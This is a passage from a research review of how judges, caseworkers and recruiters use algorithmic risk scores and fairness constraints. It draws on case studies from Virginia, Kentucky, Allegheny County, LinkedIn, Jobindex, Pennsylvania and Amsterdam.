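None of these findings show what a fairness constraint would have done in these courts. Ge and colleagues tried to estimate this by simulation, using 22,433 Virginia sentencing decisions from 2000 to 2004. They used decisions made before the tool was introduced to estimate how each judge would sentence without advice, and later decisions to estimate when each judge followed the tool. They then replaced the tool's advice with other recommendations and calculated the results for 170 judges. They measured fairness as equal opportunity, which here compares black and white defendants who did not reoffend within three years. They could observe reoffending for nearly everyone because more than 99% of these offenders were free by 2010.

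| Advice given to judges | Accuracy compared with judges alone | Judges whose decisions became less fair |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's actual tool | Lower for nearly every judge | Nearly all |
| Most accurate advice | Much higher overall | 54% |
| Most accurate advice that is fair in isolation | Higher on average, but lower for 27% of judges | 14% |
| Advice designed to be safe under any compliance | Higher for almost every judge | 2 of 170 |

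The third row is the closest test of the strong reading in the court records, because it adds a conventional fairness constraint without changing how the judges decide. The constraint improved fairness on average and did not worsen it for 86% of judges, which is evidence against the claim that constraints fail whenever the human decision process stays the same. But a state that introduced this advice would have made sentencing less fair under about 24 judges, and defendants cannot choose their judge.

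Ge and colleagues examined the judges whose fairness fell most to find the cause. These judges were more likely to follow advice that was more lenient than their usual practice if the defendant was white. The officers who accepted generous lending advice only for the favoured group showed the same pattern. The advice in the last row avoids the problem because, as the compliance theorem requires, it never recommends more leniency towards the favoured group than the judge already shows. Ge and colleagues attribute the two exceptions to errors in estimating what judges would have done without advice.

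The simulation assumes that each judge would follow the new advice in the same pattern as they followed the old tool. This may not hold, because judges might respond differently to a tool they knew to be fair or thought too lenient. The safe advice is less vulnerable to this problem than the conventionally fair advice.

The first row is also hard to reconcile with the finding that Virginia's tool had no detectable effect on racial disparities statewide. This may be partly because the two studies measured different things. Stevenson and Doleac compared actual sentences before and after the tool was introduced, while Ge and colleagues compared statistical models of judges and counted only people who did not reoffend. The actual sentences better show what the tool did, but the simulation is more useful for comparing one kind of advice with another, because any errors in the judge models affect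 all four rows.

### How much judges rely on the advice

Judges who often agree with a tool might have made the same decisions without it. The only way to be sure whether the tool's advice changes their decisions is to withhold it from some cases at random. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, did this with the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool that recommends either cash bail or release on a promise to return. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data from the trial.

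The judge departed from the tool in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation increased agreement by 5.6 percentage points. If the judge would otherwise have disagreed with about a third of recommendations, roughly one in six of those decisions changed when the judge saw the recommendation. At that rate, even a perfectly fair tool that the judge followed equally often for everyone would close only about a sixth of an existing gap. The European professionals who chose between job or loan applicants relied about as little on the advice they received.

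Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the tool made decisions more accurate. This is hard to measure because nobody knows whether people who had to post cash bail would have committed a crime if the judge had released them without it. Random assignment makes a comparison possible. Suppose that out of every 100 people, the judge alone imposes cash bail on 30 and releases 70, of whom 15 are arrested again. With the tool, the judge imposes cash bail on 34 and releases 66, of whom 13 are arrested again. Since chance decided which cases came with advice, both groups should contain the same number of people who would be arrested again if released. The judge must therefore have imposed cash bail on two more of these people when using the tool. The other two additional bail decisions must have been unnecessary, so the total number of mistakes is unchanged.

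These figures are invented, but the trial similarly found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who did not need it.

The Wisconsin result seems to conflict with the findings of *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. In that study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. For nearly 70% of judges, the overrides were no better than random. On average, the overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

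Part of the difference may come from what each study compared. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool with its own cutoffs, which were often harsher than the judge's decisions, and a harsh cutoff leads to unnecessary bail even if the tool ranks people well. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so a judge scored worse for releasing the wrong people but not for releasing more people. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so more lenient judges had released defendants similar to those a strict judge detained. The study used those releases to estimate what would have happened if the detained defendants had been released.

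The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They overrode it about as often as the other judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but differed in their use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a defendant in another case committed a serious violent crime while on release.

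A low override rate is therefore a poor fairness target, because a court that only counts overrides cannot tell skilled judges' corrections from other judges' mistakes. A tool can also have no effect, as happened in Pennsylvania, where judges largely ignored one.

### Taking the decision away from judges

If discretion undermines a uniform rule, one response is to remove the discretion. Kentucky tried this for minor cases between 2013 and 2017. People arrested for certain non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours who had low risk scores were released without money bail and without a judge seeing the case. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) compared them with people in the same counties who did not qualify.

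The share of eligible people released without a financial condition rose by 50 percentage points, more than tripling. Eligible people spent about 42% fewer hours in jail. The rate of missed court dates rose by 3.3 points, and new arrests rose by 0.7 points, an increase that could have been due to chance. Albright contrasts the rise in releases with an 11-point rise under a reform that left the choice to officials.

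The average understates the risks for people who would otherwise have faced money bail, because many of the people it covers would have been released quickly anyway, on bail they had to pay only if they broke the conditions. Albright estimates that, in the group that would have faced money bail, removing it caused 12% of those who would have come to court to miss a date. It also led to new arrests for 4.6% of those who would have avoided one. For each additional arrest, about ten people avoided a longer stay in jail. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile is a value judgement.

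An automatic rule gives the same result to two people with the same charge and the same score, so differences in how judges follow the score cannot create a gap between them. The rule does not remove gaps in who qualifies. Under the score that Kentucky used in 2011, white defendants were 10 percentage points more likely than black defendants to count as low risk, and a programme reserved for people with low scores would reproduce any such difference. People who do not qualify still go to a judge, according to Kentucky Pretrial Services, and a decision to detain matters most in more serious cases.

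Illinois applied the idea more widely in 2023, when it became the first state to end money bail. Campaigners there wanted firm rules because they had seen judges use their discretion to weaken earlier reforms. New Jersey instead left decisions to judges and changed the law, procedures and risk tool together.

The case for removing discretion depends on how the rule compares with the judges it replaces. In Kentucky in 2011, the rule was more lenient than the judges and its racial gap was about a third of theirs, so enforcing it would have helped most defendants. In Virginia, enforcing the rule would have sent many more young people to jail or prison. In Dane County, it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. In the mid-Atlantic city, it would have improved on most judges' decisions but discarded the judgement of the best ones.

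Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on human oversight will necessarily be right, because a policy's effect depends on the skill of the people it covers. They leave for future research how to help judges learn from the most skilled and, where that is not possible, how to constrain the least skilled. Setting each judge's discretion according to skill would be a fairly literal form of joint optimisation, since the right amount of authority for the algorithm would depend on who was using it. But it would be hard to introduce. To rank its judges by skill, a court would need many cases and a statistical method that few courts could apply, and it would then have to persuade elected or appointed officials to accept the ranking.

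## Records from recruiting platforms and child welfare

LinkedIn, unlike the courts, has put a formal fairness constraint into everyday use. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how it works in LinkedIn Recruiter, which companies use to search for and message candidates.

### How LinkedIn reorders a search

When a recruiter runs a search, the software finds all the members who meet the criteria and calculates the shares of men and women among them, using each member's inferred gender. Those shares become the target for the ranked list. A model scores each candidate on the likelihood of a successful hire, and a re-ranking rule then fills the list one place at a time.

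Write p for a gender's target share. Within the first k places, that gender should have at least p × k candidates, rounded down, and at most p × k, rounded up. At each place, the rule works as follows:

1. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, take the highest-scoring remaining candidate of that gender.
2. Otherwise, take the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any gender that is still below its maximum.

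Suppose that 40% of the people who meet the criteria are women, and that the five highest scores all belong to men.

| Place | Minimum number of women so far | Maximum number of men so far | Rule chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Man |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | Man |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Woman |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | Man |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | Woman |

Ranking by score alone would have put five men at the top. Geyik and colleagues treat everyone who meets the search criteria as qualified, so they regard the rule as a rough version of equal opportunity. Their version is looser than the original definition, because someone with the right job title and location may not do the job well.

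In a three-week test with hundreds of thousands of users in 2018, LinkedIn gave the new ranking to a random half of its recruiters. The share of searches with representative results, meaning that neither gender fell below its minimum at any place, rose from 33% to 95%. On average, the more under-represented gender had about 77% of its target share of the top 100 places under the old ranking and 99% under the new one. Neither the number of messages that recruiters sent nor the number that candidates accepted changed significantly. LinkedIn then extended the ranking to all its recruiters.

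These results show that the constraint worked on the output. They don't show whether the gap in final decisions changed, because Geyik and colleagues report messages only as totals. The total would be the same whether recruiters kept sending 30 of every 100 messages to women or raised that number to 40. The paper also doesn't report who was hired. In laboratory tests of the same rule, people's choices changed much less than the order of the list did. However, Geyik and colleagues mention that LinkedIn's customers were keen to find diverse candidates, so some recruiters may have welcomed the new order.

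### Danish recruiters and their recommendations

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, provides better information on who gets contacted. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to approach about a vacancy. Since 2023 they have started each job with a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. The recommendations have no fairness constraint. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs and about 1.3 million contacts over 27 months. Kaya works for Jobindex.

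Their measure is a woman's chance of being contacted by a recruiter divided by a man's, among all the CVs online that month. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and a ratio below 1 means women are less likely to be contacted.

| How candidates were found | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Manual search, recommendations skipped | 0.813 |
| Top recommendations, if recruiters had contacted them automatically | 0.699 |
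| Recommendations and manual search combined | 0.854 |
| of which chosen from the recommendations | 0.791 |
| of which found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

The combination produced the most equal contacts, especially when recruiters searched after looking at the recommendations. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination is more than the sum of its parts.

However, recruiters chose when to look at the recommendations, often based on how difficult the job seemed or which industry it was in. The ratio counts every CV online, whatever the person's occupation, and filling a construction job usually means contacting men. If recruiters skipped the recommendations more often for construction jobs, manual search would therefore look less fair even if the recommendations had no effect.

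The paper's averages suggest such self-selection. The software drew up 100 recommendations for every job, whether or not the recruiter looked at them. The ratio for these full lists was 0.659 on the jobs where recruiters looked and 0.642 across all jobs, which implies roughly 0.61 on the jobs where they did not look. Looking at a list cannot change who is on it, so this difference of about 0.05 must come from the jobs. It is about as large as the combined method's advantage over manual search (0.041 in the results table, 0.063 in the text), so self-selection could explain the whole advantage.

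A comparison within the same jobs is safer. In jobs where recruiters looked at the recommendations, the top of the list had a ratio of 0.710 and the people they chose from it had a ratio of 0.791, so the recruiters narrowed the gap in the recommendations. How they did so is less clear, because Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender in its search results. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for a diverse shortlist, consciously or not. They also found that the ratio was lowest among candidates whose entries recruiters only saw, higher among those they clicked on and highest among those they contacted.

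When Kaya and Bogers compared men and women within the same job category, men were still more likely to be contacted in 85% of the 87 categories. The ratio of women's chance of being contacted to men's was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 even in childcare, where most CVs belong to women. In executive management it was 1.39, in women's favour.

Differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in how equal the contacts were, whereas differences between judges produced most of the racial gap in Kentucky. Kaya and Bogers think this may be because all the recruiters use the same standard search engine. Jobindex does not know whom employers hired, so even these records leave out the final outcome.

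### Child abuse reports in Pittsburgh

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has the longest record of people working with a risk score outside the courts. The county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes software that staff have used since August 2016 when someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect. In the first version, one model predicted whether a court would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated, and another predicted whether someone would report the child again if the county did not investigate. Staff see the higher of the two results, on a scale from 1 to 20.

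A call screener gathers information and makes a recommendation before running the tool, and a supervisor then decides whether to investigate. The highest scores are labelled "mandatory", and the county investigates these cases unless the supervisor documents a reason not to. An investigation can bring a family help, but it also intrudes on them, so a higher investigation rate for one group could harm that group.

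*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. In that analysis, the racial gap was 20 percentage points under the policy and 9 points in the staff's decisions. The county then sent the researchers better data, and they published corrected figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

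| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The correction weakens the comparison in one respect. Cheng and colleagues chose the cutoff of 15 partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as the staff ordered. In the corrected data, it would have led to investigations of about 59% of black and white children, while the staff investigated about 47%. But a stricter policy of investigating only the children with the "mandatory" label would have covered 32.5% of black children and 20.8% of white children. That gap of 11.7 points is still larger than the staff's, so the main finding holds. The original analysis also found that the score alone made more accurate decisions than the staff, but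 in the corrected analysis its decisions are slightly less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

If staff had followed the score on a random share of calls, the gap would have ended up between 7.8 and 17.9 points. The actual gap was slightly below 7.8 points, while the equivalent gap in Kentucky's bail decisions was far above 17.9.

### A score with a wide gap can still narrow one

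Staff did better than the score alone, but this does not mean they would have done better without it. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares reports from before and after the tool was introduced, using records from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a black child than one about a white child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the racial gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or roughly half. For removals, the researchers could check the result against allegations that state law requires the county to investigate, where the score could not affect the decision to investigate.

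This improvement is larger than the 0.7 points in the corrected figures, perhaps because Rittenhouse and colleagues used a longer period and counted reports instead of children. Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, were on the team that built the tool.

A score with a wide racial gap could still narrow the gap in decisions because staff had been treating reports with the same score differently. Before the tool, they were 6 points more likely to investigate a report about a black child than one about a white child with the same score. Most of the improvement came from high-risk reports, where the default is to investigate, including when the report concerns a white family whom staff might otherwise have left alone. The default determines who must justify a decision and to whom, so the county changed its workflow as well as its technology. The records don't show what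 the score would have achieved without the default.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a risk score without such a default in a field experiment elsewhere. They gave child protection workers access to the score for some reports and withheld it for others, at random. The racial gap in investigations of low-risk children was narrower when the same workers, in the same jobs, had the score. Only about 4% of the children in that agency's cases were black, so the result may not carry over to a county like Allegheny, where more than half of the reports involve a black child.

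### Catching wrong scores

A fault in Allegheny's software let researchers test whether staff notice mistakes. For more than a year, the tool read some inputs as zero, so it displayed some scores that were too low or too high, though most were close to the correct value. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done.

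Screeners were good at spotting risk that the tool had underestimated. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. After visiting the families, investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports and 15% of the others, which suggests that the screeners' concern was justified.

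Staff were less good at spotting overestimates. They investigated 66% of all reports that the screen labelled "mandatory", and 57% of those that had the label by mistake. Below the highest scores, they showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high. Missing an overestimate can lead to an unnecessary investigation of a family.

The staff did respond to the score. The share of the highest-risk reports that they investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards, and the rise was slightly sharper for white children. This matters because staff who ignored the score would also seem to catch its errors. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, it probably helped staff catch the errors that they could still open the county's original records, which were correct, and that they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

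The second advantage may not last. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of screeners at a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced screeners' decisions followed the score more closely than those of colleagues who had worked without it. As experienced staff leave, an agency could lose the people best able to correct its tool, even if its written procedures stay the same.

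### How the screeners explained their decisions

In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues watched nine call screeners and four supervisors at work in Allegheny and interviewed them. The staff treated the score as one piece of information among many. They complained that it gave too little weight to the allegation itself. One screener wanted to close a report that had the maximum score of 20 because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing.

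Most of them also believed the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public services, and too low if they could afford private ones. Black families in the county have more contact with public services on average, so correcting for this would narrow the racial gap even if nobody thought about race. One supervisor called the narrower gap "not the intention, just the outcome", but five screeners said they did consider race, because they believed people were quicker to report black families.

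These accounts are plausible, but they came at least three years after the decisions in the data, and after the researchers had shown the staff the figures on race. Some of the staff's beliefs about the tool may also have been wrong. According to the county, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families.

Recordings of staff making decisions suggest a less deliberate process. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports, some with a risk score and some without. The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score disagreed with their own view, they attributed the difference to its reliance on old records and lack of context,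 much as the staff in Allegheny did. The researchers found only two cases in which a team changed its decision because of a high score. This suggests that workers may correct a score mainly by making decisions as they did before.

### Groups that nobody compared

All the figures from Allegheny concern race, but the legal challenges to the tool concern disability. Fortune (2023) carried an Associated Press report that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool could lead to discrimination against families with disabilities. In April 2026, the campaign group NCCPR (2026), a critic of the tool, reported that a federal judge had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a disabled couple who say the county took their child because of their disabilities. The defendants are all people, but NCCPR expects the tool to be scrutinised too if the case goes to trial. The county still uses the tool,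 in a version that dropped public assistance records in 2018. Staff who narrow a racial gap do not necessarily narrow any gap between disabled and other parents, and a county that compares final decisions only by race would not detect a disability gap.

### What an equal score would do in Allegheny

In Allegheny and at Jobindex, the algorithm's output was unequal, and people's habits made the final decisions more equal. The strong reading assumes instead that people's habits work against a fair output. But neither organisation had imposed a fairness constraint, and their records support two different predictions about what one would do.

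Suppose Allegheny adjusted its tool to recommend investigation equally often for black and white children. If staff are correcting for what they see as the tool's bias, they might go on doing so out of habit. If they still shifted the gap by 10.8 points, white children would be 10.8 points more likely than black children to face an investigation. If staff mostly decide as they did before the tool, the gap would stay at 7 or 8 points regardless of the score. The interviews in Allegheny support the first explanation, and the transcripts from Colorado support the second. The county could find out which is right by showing the adjusted score on a random half of calls, as LinkedIn did with its ranking, and comparing the investigations that staff ordered for each group.

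## Case reports on workflow, incentives and failed pilots

Decision records can show that staff departed from a score, but not whether they had read it or why they disagreed. To learn that, researchers have to ask the staff or watch them work.

### A sentencing tool that judges ignored

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature required a risk tool for sentencing, and the courts introduced one in July 2020. It gives each defendant between 0 and 18 points for characteristics such as age, sex and previous convictions. The judge never sees the score. If the risk is low or high, the words "Additional Information" appear on the sentencing form to suggest that the judge order a background report before sentencing. The state's sentencing commission hoped that these reports would help judges identify people suited to alternatives to prison.

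For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, three probation officers and four current or former commission staff. Only two judges said they consulted the tool regularly, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. One judge phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check that the tool existed. Consistent with the interviews, the commission's figures show that judges ordered reports at the same rate after the tool was introduced as before.

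Pruss attributes this mainly to the way the courts were organised. Judges had settled habits about background reports, with some ordering one for every trial case and others almost never ordering one. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, because in many counties they contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. The tool was therefore meant to change a step that judges had no wish to change and that seldom affected the sentence. Many judges also knew little about the tool. The pandemic had disrupted the commission's training, and several judges asked Pruss to show them where on the form the recommendation appeared.

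Between 2017 and 2019 the commission received more than 100 public submissions about the tool, most of them hostile and many warning of racial bias. It responded by removing the most controversial features, including the display of the score. This made the tool less dangerous but also less informative, and over half the judges told Pruss they would have preferred different information. An outside audit checked the tool's accuracy and fairness, and projected its effects assuming every judge would follow it.

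These judges almost never complied, so a fairness constraint on the tool would not have changed sentences. Unlike judges who comply selectively, they left the old gap as it was. They may also have spared some defendants harm, because a background report can take 60 days or more, and ordering one for a low-risk defendant might have kept that person in jail longer.

The evidence that judges ignored the tool is strong. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, but those who did were probably more interested in risk tools than their colleagues. Why they ignored it is less certain. Judges also ignored the tool in counties with detailed background reports, so unhelpful reports cannot be the whole explanation. Nobody tested a better-publicised or more informative version of the tool. Pruss, who discloses having campaigned against such technology, argues that courts should abandon risk tools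 because they use up resources and achieve little. The interviews support this for one weakened tool, but Kentucky's recommendation changed many bail decisions.

### Changing the inputs

Staff can also undo a constraint before the model produces any output. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in US pretrial services, most of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Virginia's pretrial officers interview defendants in jail, calculate a risk score and send the court a recommendation. The score depends partly on whether the defendant has a job. One officer counted any work that took up 20 hours a week, while a colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. Another officer admitted changing the answers on employment and drug use in borderline cases to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes keeping the new answers.

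A fairness constraint relies on staff recording the data consistently. Suppose engineers equalise release recommendations using records based on the 20-hour rule for employment. An officer who sees mostly defendants from group b then applies the 30-hour rule to everyone. More of group b will count as unemployed, and the recommendations will become unequal again. An auditor would find no overrides, and the gap would seem to come from real differences in employment.

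Some officers recommended detention in rape or child abuse cases, whatever the tool advised, because they feared blame if the defendant offended again. The same fear may also explain how Kentucky's judges responded to advice to release. One Virginia officer preferred to override the computer and let the judge overrule that decision. Under state guidelines, officers should override no more than 15% of recommendations, but they can avoid the limit by adding notes about "aggravating" circumstances. A cap on overrides may therefore lead officers to use their discretion in ways that are harder to measure.

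Riley concludes that risk tools are unlikely to guarantee racial equity. The fieldwork supports this, since it found several ways officers could get around such a guarantee. But Riley did not measure how often officers used these workarounds or how the workarounds affected racial gaps, and an officer who adjusts a borderline score may be helping someone the tool treats unfairly.

### Amsterdam's reweighted welfare model

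Amsterdam went further than Pennsylvania by correcting a measured bias and then checking the result on live cases. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw jointly investigated the project. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes what they found, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* provides the statistical detail.

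The model, Smart Check, was meant to take over from the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications need investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a wrong flag is a burden even if the applicant eventually gets the money. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics that did not include gender, nationality or age. It chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model flagged wrongly. Other measures gave a different picture of the original model:

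| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the first three measures, non-Dutch applicants fared worse, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The model also wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. When the city checked its caseworkers, it found that they, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people, and women.

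To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula. The weight for each combination of group and result is the share it would have if group and result were unrelated, divided by its actual share. Suppose the records contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom made serious errors, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. If nationality and errors were unrelated, each group would have 50 applicants with errors. A Western applicant with errors therefore gets a weight of 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25, and a non-Western applicant with errors gets 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83. For applicants without errors, the weights are reversed. The model then learns from weighted data in which nationality does not predict errors.

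Amsterdam shifted its weights in the same directions, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished in tests. In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. According to the Pulitzer Center article, it also flagged more people than the city intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed attention.

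The project manager wanted another 12 months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said that a model with such bias would have been very difficult to justify. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Screening went back to the caseworkers. The city had measured their bias but had not corrected it.

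The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, had wanted the city to stop much earlier. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that using an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its earlier criticism had persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the council's contribution as "valuable input", but the city mostly rejected its advice. The council's main objection was to screening people in this way at all, so neither equal error rates nor designing the technology and the work together would have resolved it.

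### People or new data?

Amsterdam's result suggests that fairness constraints may fail for reasons other than human behaviour, since a constraint that holds on one set of data may not hold on the next. The reversed gap was in the model's own flags, so officials could not have caused it by selectively overriding them. The results for gender also suggest that something changed between the two sets of applications. The city had corrected only for nationality, and Lighthouse Reports found that men's likelihood of being wrongly flagged had not improved on the earlier data. Yet in the pilot, women had more wrong flags than men.

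The investigators may still have contributed to the reversal. A flag counted as wrong if they decided that the application had not needed investigation, and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. Their conclusions had no consequences for applicants in the earlier test, but they did in the pilot. If investigators became more willing to clear women when real benefits were at stake, the measured gap could reverse with no change in the applicants. The reversal could also be due to chance. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

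Lighthouse Reports can explain the excess flags more easily than the reversed bias. Over half the cases in the training data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The model's threshold was therefore probably too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it.

The pilot does not test the strong reading, because Amsterdam also changed the human process. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the Dutch government's public entry on Smart Check, says that one enforcement officer checks the flag, another investigates, and an employee from a different department makes the final decision. It also mentions training and written instructions to stop staff trusting the model too much. The Pulitzer Center article says caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced them, which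 left the city with no comparison. The published results cover wrong flags but not the gap between groups in who finally received benefits.

Reweighting can also do harm when neither the data nor the staff change. Ionescu and colleagues simulated medical predictions with training and test cases from the same source. When a minority group had the higher rate of illness, the share of its ill members whom the model missed rose by 6 percentage points after reweighting. About three-quarters of the apparent improvement in equality came from worse predictions for this group. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed. In Amsterdam, reweighting by nationality widened the gap in wrong flags between full-time parents and other applicants.

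An agency could narrow down the cause of a failure by measuring the gap between groups in both the model's live outputs and the final decisions. If the outputs are still equal but the decisions are not, the cause is what people do with the advice. If the outputs have become unequal, the model or the data is the more likely cause, though staff produce some of the data, as Riley's pretrial officers did.

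### Searching the whole process for hazards

Safety engineers look for conditions that could cause an accident before one happens. In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) adapt this method to unfairness. Analysts diagram the whole process, including the people, software and decisions, and mark each point where someone could be treated unfairly. They trace how each problem could affect later decisions, rate its severity and likelihood, and propose a remedy, such as a second reviewer or a check on text written by AI. If a difference in treatment is justified, they record the reason and leave the difference in place.

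Broccia and colleagues applied the method to recruitment at a European manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and a Swiss university school with about 150. They found 15 hazards at the manufacturer, affecting about 27% of the elements in its recruitment process, and 14 at the school, affecting about 17%. Only four of the 29 hazards involved AI, which is unsurprising because staff assessed the applications themselves. One was that candidates might gain an advantage by preparing with the same language model the school used to write interview questions. Other hazards included job descriptions tailored to a favoured candidate and senior members dominating committee discussions.

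Managers accepted many of the findings but corrected some. The manufacturer's representative agreed that a CV's format could sway reviewers, but rejected a standard application form as too impersonal. At the school, managers pointed out that someone was already responsible for overseeing the appointment of professors, contrary to the analysts' assumption.

The two analysts worked separately at first, and their lists shared only 7 of the manufacturer's 15 hazards and 6 of the school's 14, so another pair might well produce a different list. The study shows that managers found the method useful, but not that it makes hiring fairer, because neither organisation tested the remedies and no job applicants took part.

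Process mapping is useful for joint optimisation mainly because it requires designers to state in advance where human behaviour could undo a constraint, which a fair test of the conditional reading also requires. If Pennsylvania's commission had mapped sentencing and interviewed judges, it would probably have learned that background reports rarely changed their minds. Amsterdam is less likely to have learned from a process map that its correction would not hold on new applications.

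### Why failures dominate the case reports

Researchers can study failed systems through the lawsuits, public inquiries and angry users that follow. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), for example, examines abandoned systems, including one that Idaho used to set care budgets for disabled people. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is little evidence on how public-sector AI behaves inside the organisations that use it.

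Published cases can overstate how often fairness constraints fail if researchers investigate failures more often than successes. Suppose that 100 agencies adopt fairness constraints and 20 of them fail. If researchers investigate half the failures but only 5% of the successes, they will publish ten reports of failure and four of success. The failure rate among published cases would be 71%, while the true rate is 20%. Amsterdam is a partial exception, because Lighthouse Reports requested the city's records in January 2023, before the live pilot began.

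A case report can still establish that a mechanism exists, since one good example is enough. The Pennsylvania case supports the idea behind joint optimisation better than the Amsterdam case does, because the designers of Pennsylvania's tool targeted a step that mattered little to the judges. But this is evidence only about why one design had no effect. Joint optimisation also implies that designing the tool and the judges' work together would have done better, which Pennsylvania never tried.

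## Attempts to redesign the human side

If the best technology depends on the people who use it, changing how those people work should improve what a fair model can achieve. Joint optimisation does not imply that every redesign will help, so one failed training course would not refute it. But the advice to redesign is of little use unless someone can find a change that narrows a gap between groups.

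### Showing people the model's bias

Decision-makers rarely see whether a model treats groups differently. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a chart that shows them this. They asked 48 Americans without professional experience to grant or deny parole to candidates whose criminal histories came from real records. They copied each history across races and sexes so that no group had a worse record than another.

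Each participant worked under three conditions, in varying order: unaided, with a recommendation, and with a recommendation plus the chart. The chart showed how biased the model was, which race it harmed and which inputs contributed to the bias. The researchers invented the recommendations and the charts. The recommendations were right half the time, so following them could not improve accuracy.

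| | Alone | Advice | Advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
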